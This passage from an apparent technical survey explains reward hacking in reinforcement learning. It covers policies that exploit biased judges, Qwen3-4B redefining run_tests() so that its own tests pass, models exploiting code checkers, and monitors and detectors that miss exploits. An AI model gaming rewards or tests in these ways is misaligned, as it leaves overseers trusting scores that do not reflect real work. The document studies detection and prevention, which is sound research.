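| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
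| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |

The last column gives the score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the VerInstruct runs, and on HealthBench for the others. Training without a planted bias raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six exploiting runs finished below those final scores. But the HealthBench runs with the lexical and tone biases still finished above the 42.8 the model scored before training, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown an improvement, and the loss is visible only in a comparison with the run without the bias.

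An outside benchmark can miss the loss too. On Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, the VerInstruct policy that learned to praise itself scored 10.5, and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same habits as the biased judge. If so, Arena-Hard isn't an independent metric for this failure.

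In the two combinations marked "None", the bonus was the same size, but the policy never exploited it. Wang and colleagues think that blessings are too rare in answers to VerInstruct tasks, and three-part layouts too rare in medical answers, for the policy to find them by chance within the usual training time. They did not test this with longer runs. Whatever the reason, a gap that stays flat during training doesn't prove that the judge is sound.

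### Why a policy finds some flaws sooner

The odds ratio in the table is Wang and colleagues' explanation for the differences in timing. It compares how common the planted feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature among successes) / (odds of the feature among failures)

If a feature appeared in 20 percent of successful answers and 10 percent of failed ones, the ratio would be (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. When the ratio is above 1, the feature is more common in successful answers, so training that reinforces those answers also reinforces the feature, and the policy soon produces it often enough to benefit from the bonus. When the ratio is below 1, ordinary learning discourages the feature.

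Within each dataset, the onsets fall in the predicted order. But there are only six onsets, each from a single run, and a further test supports the prediction less than Wang and colleagues suggest. They repeated two of the combinations with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held throughout. But at 0.3 the order was the reverse of the one predicted. The format bias on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, while the lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio, 0.79, and an earlier onset, at step 133. The order was also wrong at 1.0. Comparing across datasets may be unfair, but this test allows no other comparison.

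How often a model already shows the rewarded behavior before training is another possible factor. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes small experiments that trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on a reward with a planted bonus for a single arbitrary word. The model took longer to exploit the bonus when the word was rarer at the start, but it still learned to. When it wrote stories about an ancient forest, 7.81 percent of its first stories contained "forgotten", and half did by step 11. "Midnight" started at 1.56 percent and took 18 steps to reach half, and "copper" started at 0.31 percent and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent and had reached 47.7 percent when the run stopped at step 100.

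The difficulty of the honest task also affects how quickly the model learns the exploit. In a second series, the model wrote short pieces under rules about things like sentence length and commas, with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". When an answer had to pass every rule to score, the model almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of all answers by step 38. When the score was the average over seven rules, which the model could gradually improve, "silver" took 77 steps to become that common. This follows from how advantages are calculated. If every answer in a group fails the task equally, their advantages differ only because of the bonus, so training reinforces the answers that contain "silver". Prime Intellect even found that banning the letter "v", which rules out "silver", made the exploit more likely, because the ban made the honest score harder to raise.

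None of these accounts is a general law. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a higher starting rate of exploitation did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset in its coding environment.

Once a policy has found an exploit, how fast the exploit spreads seems to depend on how easily the policy can perform it. In five of the six CHERRL runs, the planted feature became at least 40 percent more common within 100 steps of the onset. The format bias, which favored a three-part layout, spread more slowly. When asked outright for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout in 66 percent of tries and the others in at least 95 percent. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely affected the pace, and the layout always took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent. A slow rise can therefore mean that the exploit is hard to perform, even if the incentive is strong.

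### Finding the onset from logs

Researchers can also use known onsets to test detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs containing only the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and total score. The agent can't see the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears at various steps, and narrows down when the count starts to rise.

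The better of two versions missed the official onsets by 120 steps in total over the six runs, an average of 20. The format run accounts for 82 of those steps, though the estimate there fell inside the official range. Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed by 198 steps using the same underlying model. Two simpler monitors, which looked at 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so these scores don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

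The agent was much better at identifying when behaviour changed than what had changed. On the HealthBench run with the self-praise bias, its second version put the onset at step 459, one step from the official one, but mislabelled the exploit as a format template. On the lexical run, it cited the right "feel free" phrases as evidence but labelled the problem self-praise. An engineer who trusted those labels would have looked for the wrong term in the reward.

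### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a flaw that was already present in finished reward models, not a planted one. Its ground truth comes from a simulator that records which objects the robot moved. The main reward model it studies is Robometer, which scores a robot's attempt from eight camera frames and a written instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer, but the robot's starting policy, trained by supervised learning, sometimes opened the upper drawer instead.

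Luo and colleagues trained this policy on Robometer's score and, as a control, on the simulator's measure of whether the middle drawer was open. They then ran the policies on a real robot arm without further training. The table gives percentages of attempts, and "wrong drawer" covers only attempts that also failed at the task.

| Training reward | Simulator: success | Simulator: wrong drawer | Robot: success | Robot: wrong drawer |
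|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Training with Robometer raised both success and wrong-drawer failures in all five runs. Training with the control reward raised only success, so the task and the training method did not cause the increase in wrong-drawer failures. The difference between the two rewards is less certain on the real robot, where wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 points more common after Robometer training than after control training, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25.

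Two standard checks would have passed this reward. One is that success rises in training, which it did. The other is that the reward model separates successes from failures, and on the starting policy's attempts Robometer did so with an AUROC of 0.850. But that figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts that mostly got nowhere, and Robometer ranked successes above these with an AUROC of 0.914. For the 72 wrong-drawer failures the figure was 0.539, little better than guessing. Weighted by their numbers, these give

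(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

so the easy failures hid the hard ones.

The same scores predict what training will do. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that is best under the penalised objective has a known form:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

When optimisation is weak, a kind of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer attempt can replace any other kind. Robometer gave an average reward of 0.61 to wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 to successes and 0.32 to all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures and successes both scored well above the overall average, so both should replace attempts that made no progress, even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes.

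Luo and colleagues also tested the rule on a second task, making their predictions before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack replaced a correct one, and Luo and colleagues compared the scores of the two. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes from one of the two positions. With a near-red decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so they predicted that wrong stacks would increase. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent. For two other arrangements they predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18 percent to zero.

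The prediction held in all nine studies, and in seven of them it was made before training. The check requires 120 to 512 labelled attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. Someone has to think of the failure first, since a person or a simulator must label the wrong-object attempts. The check also can't detect in advance any behaviour that first appears during training.

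To correct the flaw they had diagnosed, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state after each attempt, put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score them. Attempts that opened the upper drawer then looked as if little had happened, and their average score fell to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on the new score no longer increased wrong-drawer failures much, as the table's last row shows. On the stacking task, the same training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 percent.

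In a further control, rendering the final state a second time without moving anything back still increased wrong-object failures on both tasks, so the benefit came from removing credit for the other objects. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers. The repair needs a simulator during training, but the improved policies kept their advantage on the real arm.

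### Flaws that training does not find

A model may not learn to exploit a planted flaw. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt that largely did not work. The group created about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, plus a secure checker to identify genuine solutions. Some exploits only required putting a particular string in a comment. Across many variations of the training method, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the exploits very slowly or not at all, unless they were prompted to look for them.

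The difference between the two checkers' scores was also an unreliable count of exploits. In many cases the insecure checker had too few tests and passed an honest but buggy solution. A gap between a written reward and a stricter one can therefore come from weak tests even when the policy isn't exploiting them.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Models with similar ability to find exploits can therefore differ widely in how often they use them unprompted, so a flaw that one model rarely exploits may be serious for another.

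Results from a later EleutherAI model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, suggest that the supply of usable flaws also matters. EleutherAI trained Qwen3-8B on documents describing the exploits, and its exploit rate when asked to cheat rose from 0.9 to 2.1 percent. During reinforcement learning, the model switched almost entirely to exploits within tens of steps when the problems offered many exploits of the three kinds it already tended to use, but not when those kinds were scarce.

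Researchers can make a planted flaw easier to discover by making it larger, but the experiment then becomes less realistic. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) lets the policy edit the program that grades it, and states that this is meant to make exploitation observable and doesn't represent how production systems are set up. Describing the loophole in the prompt can instead teach the policy to exploit it mainly when the description is present, which is a narrower habit than the one that worries developers. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models told about a loophole during training exploited it almost every time, but almost stopped when the description was absent at test time.

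Experiments that plant a single flaw also leave out the interactions seen in the theory, where the effect of one reward term depends on the terms competing with it. CHERRL's design would allow several biases in one run, but its experiments used one at a time.

### Different results from the same reward

*Steering RL Training* (2025) avoids the discovery problem by using a small loophole that the prompt barely hints at. Qwen3-4B solves programming problems, and the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer. It doesn't mention that the model can define that function itself and so replace the tests. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every run without countermeasures, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and afterwards 79 percent of its answers passed only its own version of the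 tests. After the same training with the loophole closed, about zero percent did.

Results varied much more when the researchers tried to suppress the exploit. One countermeasure was a monitor that withheld the reward for a correct answer whenever it flagged an exploit. They set its accuracy at 90 percent by flipping a tenth of the true labels, then trained three times from different random seeds. Two runs avoided the exploit and one learned it, for an average exploit rate of 15 percent. Across the countermeasures, most runs either avoided the exploit or reached a rate of 40 to 60 percent, so averages like this one don't describe individual runs.

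The reward arithmetic explains how the penalty could fail. A correct answer earned 3 points and a properly formatted one 0.5. An exploit that the monitor caught kept only the 0.5, while one that slipped through earned 3.5, so the average exploit was worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest wrong answer earned 0.5. On problems the model couldn't solve, exploiting was still the better choice. In the run that failed, the monitor happened to miss a few exploits at around step 50, when they were still rare, and training reinforced them. The two clean runs had the same incentive, but an investigator who had trained only one of them would have concluded that the penalty had fixed the reward.

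## Comparing the training reward with independent metrics

Most training runs have no deliberately planted flaw and no matching run without the flaw to compare with. Developers watch the reward and usually the KL divergence from the starting model. The reward rises both when a policy improves and when it learns an exploit. *Evaluation Blindness* points out that both curves can look normal while answers get worse, because the reward is the only measure of quality inside the training loop. The decline shows up only in a separate evaluation, which many teams skip or run only once, at the end of training.

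### What makes a metric independent

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a reward, which is a training signal, from a metric, which is a claim about performance. A metric is independent only if training never used it, even indirectly. For example, a team that keeps the checkpoint that scores best on a benchmark has selected partly for the benchmark's errors. A benchmark also isn't independent if its questions have leaked into the training text.

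The metric's errors must also differ from the reward's. Two language-model judges may both favour confident, tidy answers, as the judges in CHERRL and Arena-Hard seem to have done. Using a second judge from another developer makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Finally, the metric has to score the policy's own outputs. The textbook suggests computing the correlation between reward and metric across evaluation episodes. This is a useful check on the current policy, but Pan and colleagues' results showed that the correlation may not hold for a later one.

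### A reward for format alone

A small run used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and rewarded the model only for putting its final answer inside the requested tags. The reward curve alone would look like a complete success, since the share of answers in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000 over 100 training steps. Over the same steps, accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025, with most of the drop coming by step 20, when it was 0.060.

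The cause is easy to identify here because the reward has a single term. That term gives no credit for correctness, so the fault is an omission. A second run rewarded correct answers instead, and format compliance fell from 0.390 to 0.062. In a third run, which gave correctness a weight of 0.7 and format a weight of 0.3, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838. Each result comes from one random seed.

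A related run shows that the way a model generates its answers can change whether training appears to help. The reward checked the last number in each answer. When the model sampled words according to their predicted probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325 over training, but this was measured with the same checker as the reward, so it wasn't independent. When the model always chose the most probable word, a separate judge put accuracy at 0.32 after training, against 0.46 for the untrained model. That test covered only 50 problems, few enough for chance to explain the fall.

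### The proxy-against-gold curve

Systematic comparison of this kind goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the labels, and then optimised policies against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

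They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward gained since the start followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets the early gain and β the rate at which it erodes. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, best-of-n would reach its highest gold reward, 2.5, at d = 5 and lose all of it again by d = 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

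They link α and β to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy then selects partly for lucky noise, and if both quantities follow a normal distribution,

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the true score and the proxy's noise have equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 brings a true gain of 1. The gap between the scores widens as the proxy score rises, but the true score never falls. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, and this noise alone does not explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mostly from proxies inaccurately scoring answers unlike those in their training data, but they did not test this separately.

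The gold model may share errors with the proxies, and the experiment can't measure any difference between its labels and what people want.

The decline can also happen without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference pairs without one, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

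A gold score can also stop rising because the preference data has no more information to give. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified setting in which the quality of possible answers varies independently and normally:

true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, σ is the spread of quality, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. More data helps slowly, since increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 11 percent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

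The rise and fall also occur when a language-model judge supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, too much to grade every training answer. The score it gave peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

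Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve by a constant, so it couldn't make the curves diverge. This is true only if the bias is the same size for every answer. If a gold judge always marks down bulleted summaries, its scores would fall as such summaries became more common, even though its grading hadn't changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors may vary with the policy, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the answers had changed. Both analyses pointed to template-like shortcuts.

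### Classifying each step of training

A curve averages over many prompts, some of which may get better as others get worse. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, compares the answers to each prompt at one saved checkpoint with the answers at the next. The method has four steps:

1. Score both answers with the learned reward model and with a main judge, a Claude model that rates helpfulness from 1 to 10.
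2. Subtract the earlier scores from the later ones, treating any difference smaller than 10⁻⁸ as zero.
3. Label the transition by the signs of the two differences.
4. Add a separate flag, "evaluator gaming", if a second judge from OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from the main judge.

The last column of the table gives the number of transitions under "aggressive PPO", a run with no KL penalty. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the algorithm from which GRPO derives.

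| Learned reward | Main judge | Label | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one of the two changed | | Mixed or ambiguous | 126 |

The full study covers 1,920 transitions on 64 prompts. Aggressive PPO had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 37 of 256 transitions (14.45 percent). In 3 of the 12 settings, the average scores showed no hacking between any two checkpoints, although individual prompts did. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of aggressive PPO, the average learned reward fell and the judge's average score rose, but on 12 of the 64 prompts the learned reward rose and the judge's score fell.

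The labels depend on very small changes in noisy scores. If the learned reward and the judge's score had moved up and down at random, the 120 transitions in which both changed would split into four groups of about 30, and 37 isn't far above that. Each judge scored each answer only once, so the size of the noise is unknown. Results from the reference settings, which did not use PPO, suggest that noise is present. In at least four comparisons, the average learned reward stayed the same to within 10⁻⁸ while the main judge's average changed, as would happen if the judge gave identical answers different scores. Requiring changes of at least 0.2 cuts hacking transitions across all settings from 127 to 86 and removes every case found in the averages.

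Abahana also trained a model to predict hacking from measurements taken before each transition, such as the scores, KL divergence and answer length. The model had an AUROC of 0.821. It caught 79 percent of hacking transitions, but only about one in six of its warnings was correct.

Chance may account for part of this success. The strongest predictor of hacking was a high score from the main judge, and a low learned reward also raised the predicted risk. Unusually high scores tend to fall at the next measurement and unusually low ones tend to rise, so chance alone can produce the falling judge score and rising reward that the scheme labels as hacking. The result also may not carry over to new prompts or larger models, because the same prompts appeared in the training and test data and the policies were about the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

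The signs miss some exploits. Wahi notes that a policy may exploit the reward from the beginning, or raise it without changing quality. In Abahana's scheme, the second case would count as mixed or ambiguous.

### Looking for exploitation in old logs

Developers sometimes want to use records from an old policy to judge a new one before deploying it. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests whether such records can be used to distinguish exploitation of the reward from a harmless change. In Wordle, a player guesses a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The flawed reward was higher for yellow tiles than for green ones. The true score was higher for solving the word in fewer guesses.

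Seven attempts to produce an exploiting policy with GRPO failed, so the exploiting policies instead learned by imitating a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. One of them solved 64.5 percent of games, against 53.0 percent for the starting policy, but it took more guesses, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A metric that counted only solved games would have shown an improvement. Another candidate seemed to lower the true score by 0.051, but two repeats gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the researchers withdrew it.

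The records came from 2,000 games by an earlier policy. Off-policy evaluation gives each recorded game a weight:

w = product over all guesses of (new policy's probability of the guess / old policy's probability of it)

A common measure of how much the records can reveal is the effective sample size, here as a share of the n games:

(Σw)² / (n × Σw²)

It equals 1 when all the weights are equal and approaches zero when a few games dominate. The study treats estimates as unreliable when it is below 0.05. The table's last column gives the share of the new policy's guesses that the old policy made almost only through deliberate random exploration.

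| New policy | True score against the starting policy | Effective share of the records | Share of unfamiliar guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | About the same | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Genuine improvement | Higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse on both scores | Lower | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Exploiting, solves more games | Lower | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Exploiting, rarely solves a game | Lower | 0.00 | 0.15 |
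| Withdrawn candidate | About the same | 0.00 | 0.12 |

A low effective share shows that the new policy plays differently from the old one, which can happen because it improved as well as because it exploits the reward. For a fairer test, the study compared an exploiting policy with a harmless one whose weights varied about as much. None of six diagnostics was clearly better at tracking the gap between reward and true score than at tracking distance from the old policy. Determining whether a policy was exploiting the reward still required playing new games and scoring them.

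The share of unfamiliar guesses looks more promising, since it was low for both the harmless variation and the improvement. But the withdrawn candidate reached a share of 0.12 without a stable loss of true score. All the exploiting policies also learned from versions of one scripted player. An exploit made of ordinary guesses might not raise this share.

### Reading transcripts

A language model can also read a record of what the policy did and judge whether it exploited the reward. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests this on 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts, and software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45 percent when it read transcripts one at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. F1 accounts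 for both missed cases and false alarms, and these scores are averaged over the exploiting and honest classes, so 63 percent is not the share of exploits that GPT-5.2 caught.

Detectors were better at recognising altered tests than at exploits that depended on context, such as the use of leaked information. They often classified a shortcut as acceptable if the user in the transcript had accepted it or the agent had openly described it.

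Later results look much better on average. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven datasets and tested six models on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUROC of 0.962. However, of the models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long transcripts with tool use. Those two also differed in their labels and types of exploit, so tool use may not be the reason.

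Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when exploitation is rare. Qwen 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of honest examples, and GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3 percent. If 10 transcripts in 1,000 contained an exploit, Qwen's rate would produce about 35 false alarms alongside at most 10 correct ones.

A correct flag identifies a behaviour but not its origin. A model that writes expected test answers into its code may have learned to do so from being rewarded for passing tests, or from text it was trained on before reinforcement learning began.

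### When a better policy is harder to monitor

A monitor can miss a larger share of failures even if it never changes. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray. Training used the simulator's classification of which attempts succeeded. A vision-language model, which interprets images, also classified the attempts, but its verdicts did not affect training. The average success rate was 66.8 percent without training and 97.0 percent with it.

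Guan and colleagues tracked failures in which the arm still held the cube above the tray floor. These fell from 15.9 to 1.75 percent of attempts, but the share that the monitor wrongly passed rose from 31.1 to 50.0 percent. The two changes combine as

missed failures per attempt = failures per attempt × share missed

which gives about 5.0 percent without training and 0.9 percent with it. The robot became safer to leave unwatched, although the monitor was now missing half of the remaining failures of this kind.

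The camera angle explains much of the change. After training, more of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, where the rim can hide the gap beneath the cube. In a separate test, the monitor wrongly passed 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it. An earlier test set for this view contained only cubes held above the rim, so the monitor had appeared to have no weakness from this angle.

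The result comes from one monitor, one task, one camera view and a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings. The share missed rose by 18.9 points, but it also rose by 10.3 points in a control that refitted those settings to all attempts, including the failures, so improvement at the task wasn't the only cause.

### From a gap to a cause

A gap that grows by more than the noise shows that the reward and the metric have diverged on the policy's outputs. The cause can be a term that gives too much reward, a missing term, selection for scores that are high by chance, or a bias in the metric. The size of the gap doesn't show which of these is responsible, and Wahi recommends reporting both scores alongside it. If the two scores share errors, both can be wrong without a gap appearing.

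*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends plotting each reward term separately, inspecting the episodes with the highest rewards, and writing scripted policies to test suspected loopholes. Separate plots can rule out a term that never changed, but several terms may rise together. Suppose a policy is rewarded for both length and citations, and both terms rise while readers' ratings fall. Longer answers have room for more citations, and each citation adds words, so rewarding either one alone could have increased both.

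## Splitting the value of an action by reward term

Reward decomposition can show which reward term favours one action over another. The learner keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each term, so an investigator can compare two actions term by term, even if the policy rarely takes one of them. For example, when a policy earns reward for both length and citations, plotting the two terms shows how much of each reward it collected, but the separate estimates can show which term favoured a long answer over a shorter one.

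### Why the parts add up

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of terms:

R = Σ_c w_c R_c

Writing E for the average and substituting this sum into the action value of a fixed policy gives

Q(s, a) = E[Σ_t γᵗ Σ_c w_c R_c] = Σ_c w_c E[Σ_t γᵗ R_c] = Σ_c w_c Q_c(s, a)

The middle step uses linearity of expectation, which says that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the quantities depend on one another. The component value Q_c is therefore the average discounted amount of term c that follows the action. The identity is exact however complicated each term is as a function of the state, as long as the code adds the terms together. But every component value must be computed for the same policy, the one trained to maximize the total reward.

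### Learning the parts

Q-learning uses its estimate for the next state to correct its estimate for the current one, which is called bootstrapping. In the decomposed version, the program first finds the next action that is best for the total,

a⁺ = the action a′ with the largest Σ_c w_c Q_c(s′, a′)

and then uses that same action to update every component:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

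In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) had several subagents each learn from a separate reward, while a central arbitrator took the action with the highest summed value. They found that the system reached the best policy if every subagent used Sarsa, an algorithm that bootstraps from the action the system actually takes next. Overall behaviour was worse if each subagent instead used the next action with the highest value for its own reward, as it would if it were learning alone.

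Adding the components can mislead when each one assumes the later actions that are best for it alone. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues trained a program this way in a small grid world in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). It stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ran out. Taking the treasure would have earned 15 points and ended the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking into the wall once and then taking the treasure is worth 14.85, so the treasure component was only slightly lower for the wall move. The gold component for that move was the value of going to collect some gold bars next. The sum counted both plans, although the program could follow only one at a time. Any gold estimate above 0.15 therefore gave walking into the wall a higher total than taking the treasure.

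In 2018, between these two papers, Erwig, Fern and colleagues began using decomposition for explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They replaced Russell and Zimdars's subagents with labelled reward terms and kept the Sarsa update. Because a program explores at random during training, its Sarsa values reflect the reward lost to random mistakes that it will stop making once training ends. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoided this problem with the a⁺ rule, which they adapted from an older multi-agent algorithm. They proved that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, each component converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof covers tables of values and doesn't extend to neural networks. Their networks came close to the exact values on the grid world, but had one input per cell, which makes them little different from tables.

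### Comparing two actions

Erwig and colleagues called the list of gaps between two actions a reward difference explanation. For term c, the gap is

Δ_c = Q_c(s, A) − Q_c(s, B)

Suppose a walking robot can take a fast step, A, or a careful one, B, and all the weights are 1:

| Term | Value of A | Value of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Energy | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Falling | −2 | 0 | −2 |
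| Total | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The robot takes the fast step because its advantage in speed outweighs its higher energy use and risk of falling. Such a list becomes hard to read when there are many terms, so Erwig and colleagues also defined the minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of positive gaps that together outweigh all the negative gaps. Here the negative gaps total 3 and speed alone contributes 5, so speed is sufficient. Adding positive gaps from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds the negative total gives this set.

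Juozapaitis and colleagues added a set of disadvantages to show why every member of the positive set is needed. It is the smallest set of negative gaps that would outweigh the positive set once that set's smallest member is removed. In the robot's case, speed is the only member of the positive set, so removing it leaves nothing to outweigh and the falling gap alone is enough.

Erwig and colleagues tried this method on a program that collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. The reward has nine terms, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state, the program moved right when it could have moved up. Four terms favoured moving up, by a total of 0.20. The three fruit terms that most favoured moving right outweighed them, with a total of 0.22, so it took three terms to explain the choice. For the great majority of action pairs, one term was enough.

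A term that is sufficient to explain a choice may not be necessary for it. Suppose a long answer scores 5 points more than a short one for length, 4 more for citations, and 3 less for readability. The minimal explanation lists only length, but if the designer removed the length term and the other values stayed the same, the long answer would still win by 1 point. The explanation also depends on how the designer divides the reward. If the robot's speed term were split into five terms with gaps of 1 each, it would take four of them to outweigh the 3-point disadvantage, and none would look important by itself.

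### A lander that relies on shaping

In Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task, a program fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down on a pad. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. The reward also includes a fuel penalty and shaping terms for getting closer to the pad, moving slowly, staying upright and touching the ground with the legs. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained policies that consistently landed. Near the pad, the terms for speed and distance accounted for the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing, although the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most there. Shaping terms also dominated most of the other decisions they examined.

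The theory of shaping makes this more surprising. A potential-based term shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so with correct estimates its gap between any two actions is zero. A large gap on a shaping term means either that the term isn't potential-based for the discount factor in use or that the estimates are wrong. Designers who find such a gap have reason to check whether the shaping has changed the best policy. The gap alone isn't evidence of failure, and these policies did land.

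MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, where there is no short list of alternatives to compare. They measure a term's influence. Ideally, this would be the distance between the action that the best policy takes and the one it would take if the designer removed the term and found the best policy again. That would require training twice, so they keep the current values, subtract one component and compare the directions in which each version would push the action:

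influence of term c = λ‖∇Q − ∇(Q − w_c Q_c)‖ = λ‖w_c ∇Q_c‖

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the action and λ is the size of a training step. The shorter form on the right follows by subtraction. Influence therefore measures how steeply a term's value changes with the action, so a term that gives a large reward whatever the policy does has almost no influence. Dividing each influence by their sum gives shares that one can track through training.

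These shares need careful reading when a policy is already good. At the best action, the terms' slopes sum to zero, unless that action lies at the edge of the allowed range. If only two terms vary with the action, their slopes are then equal and opposite, so each term has a share of one half, even if one contributes much more to the total.

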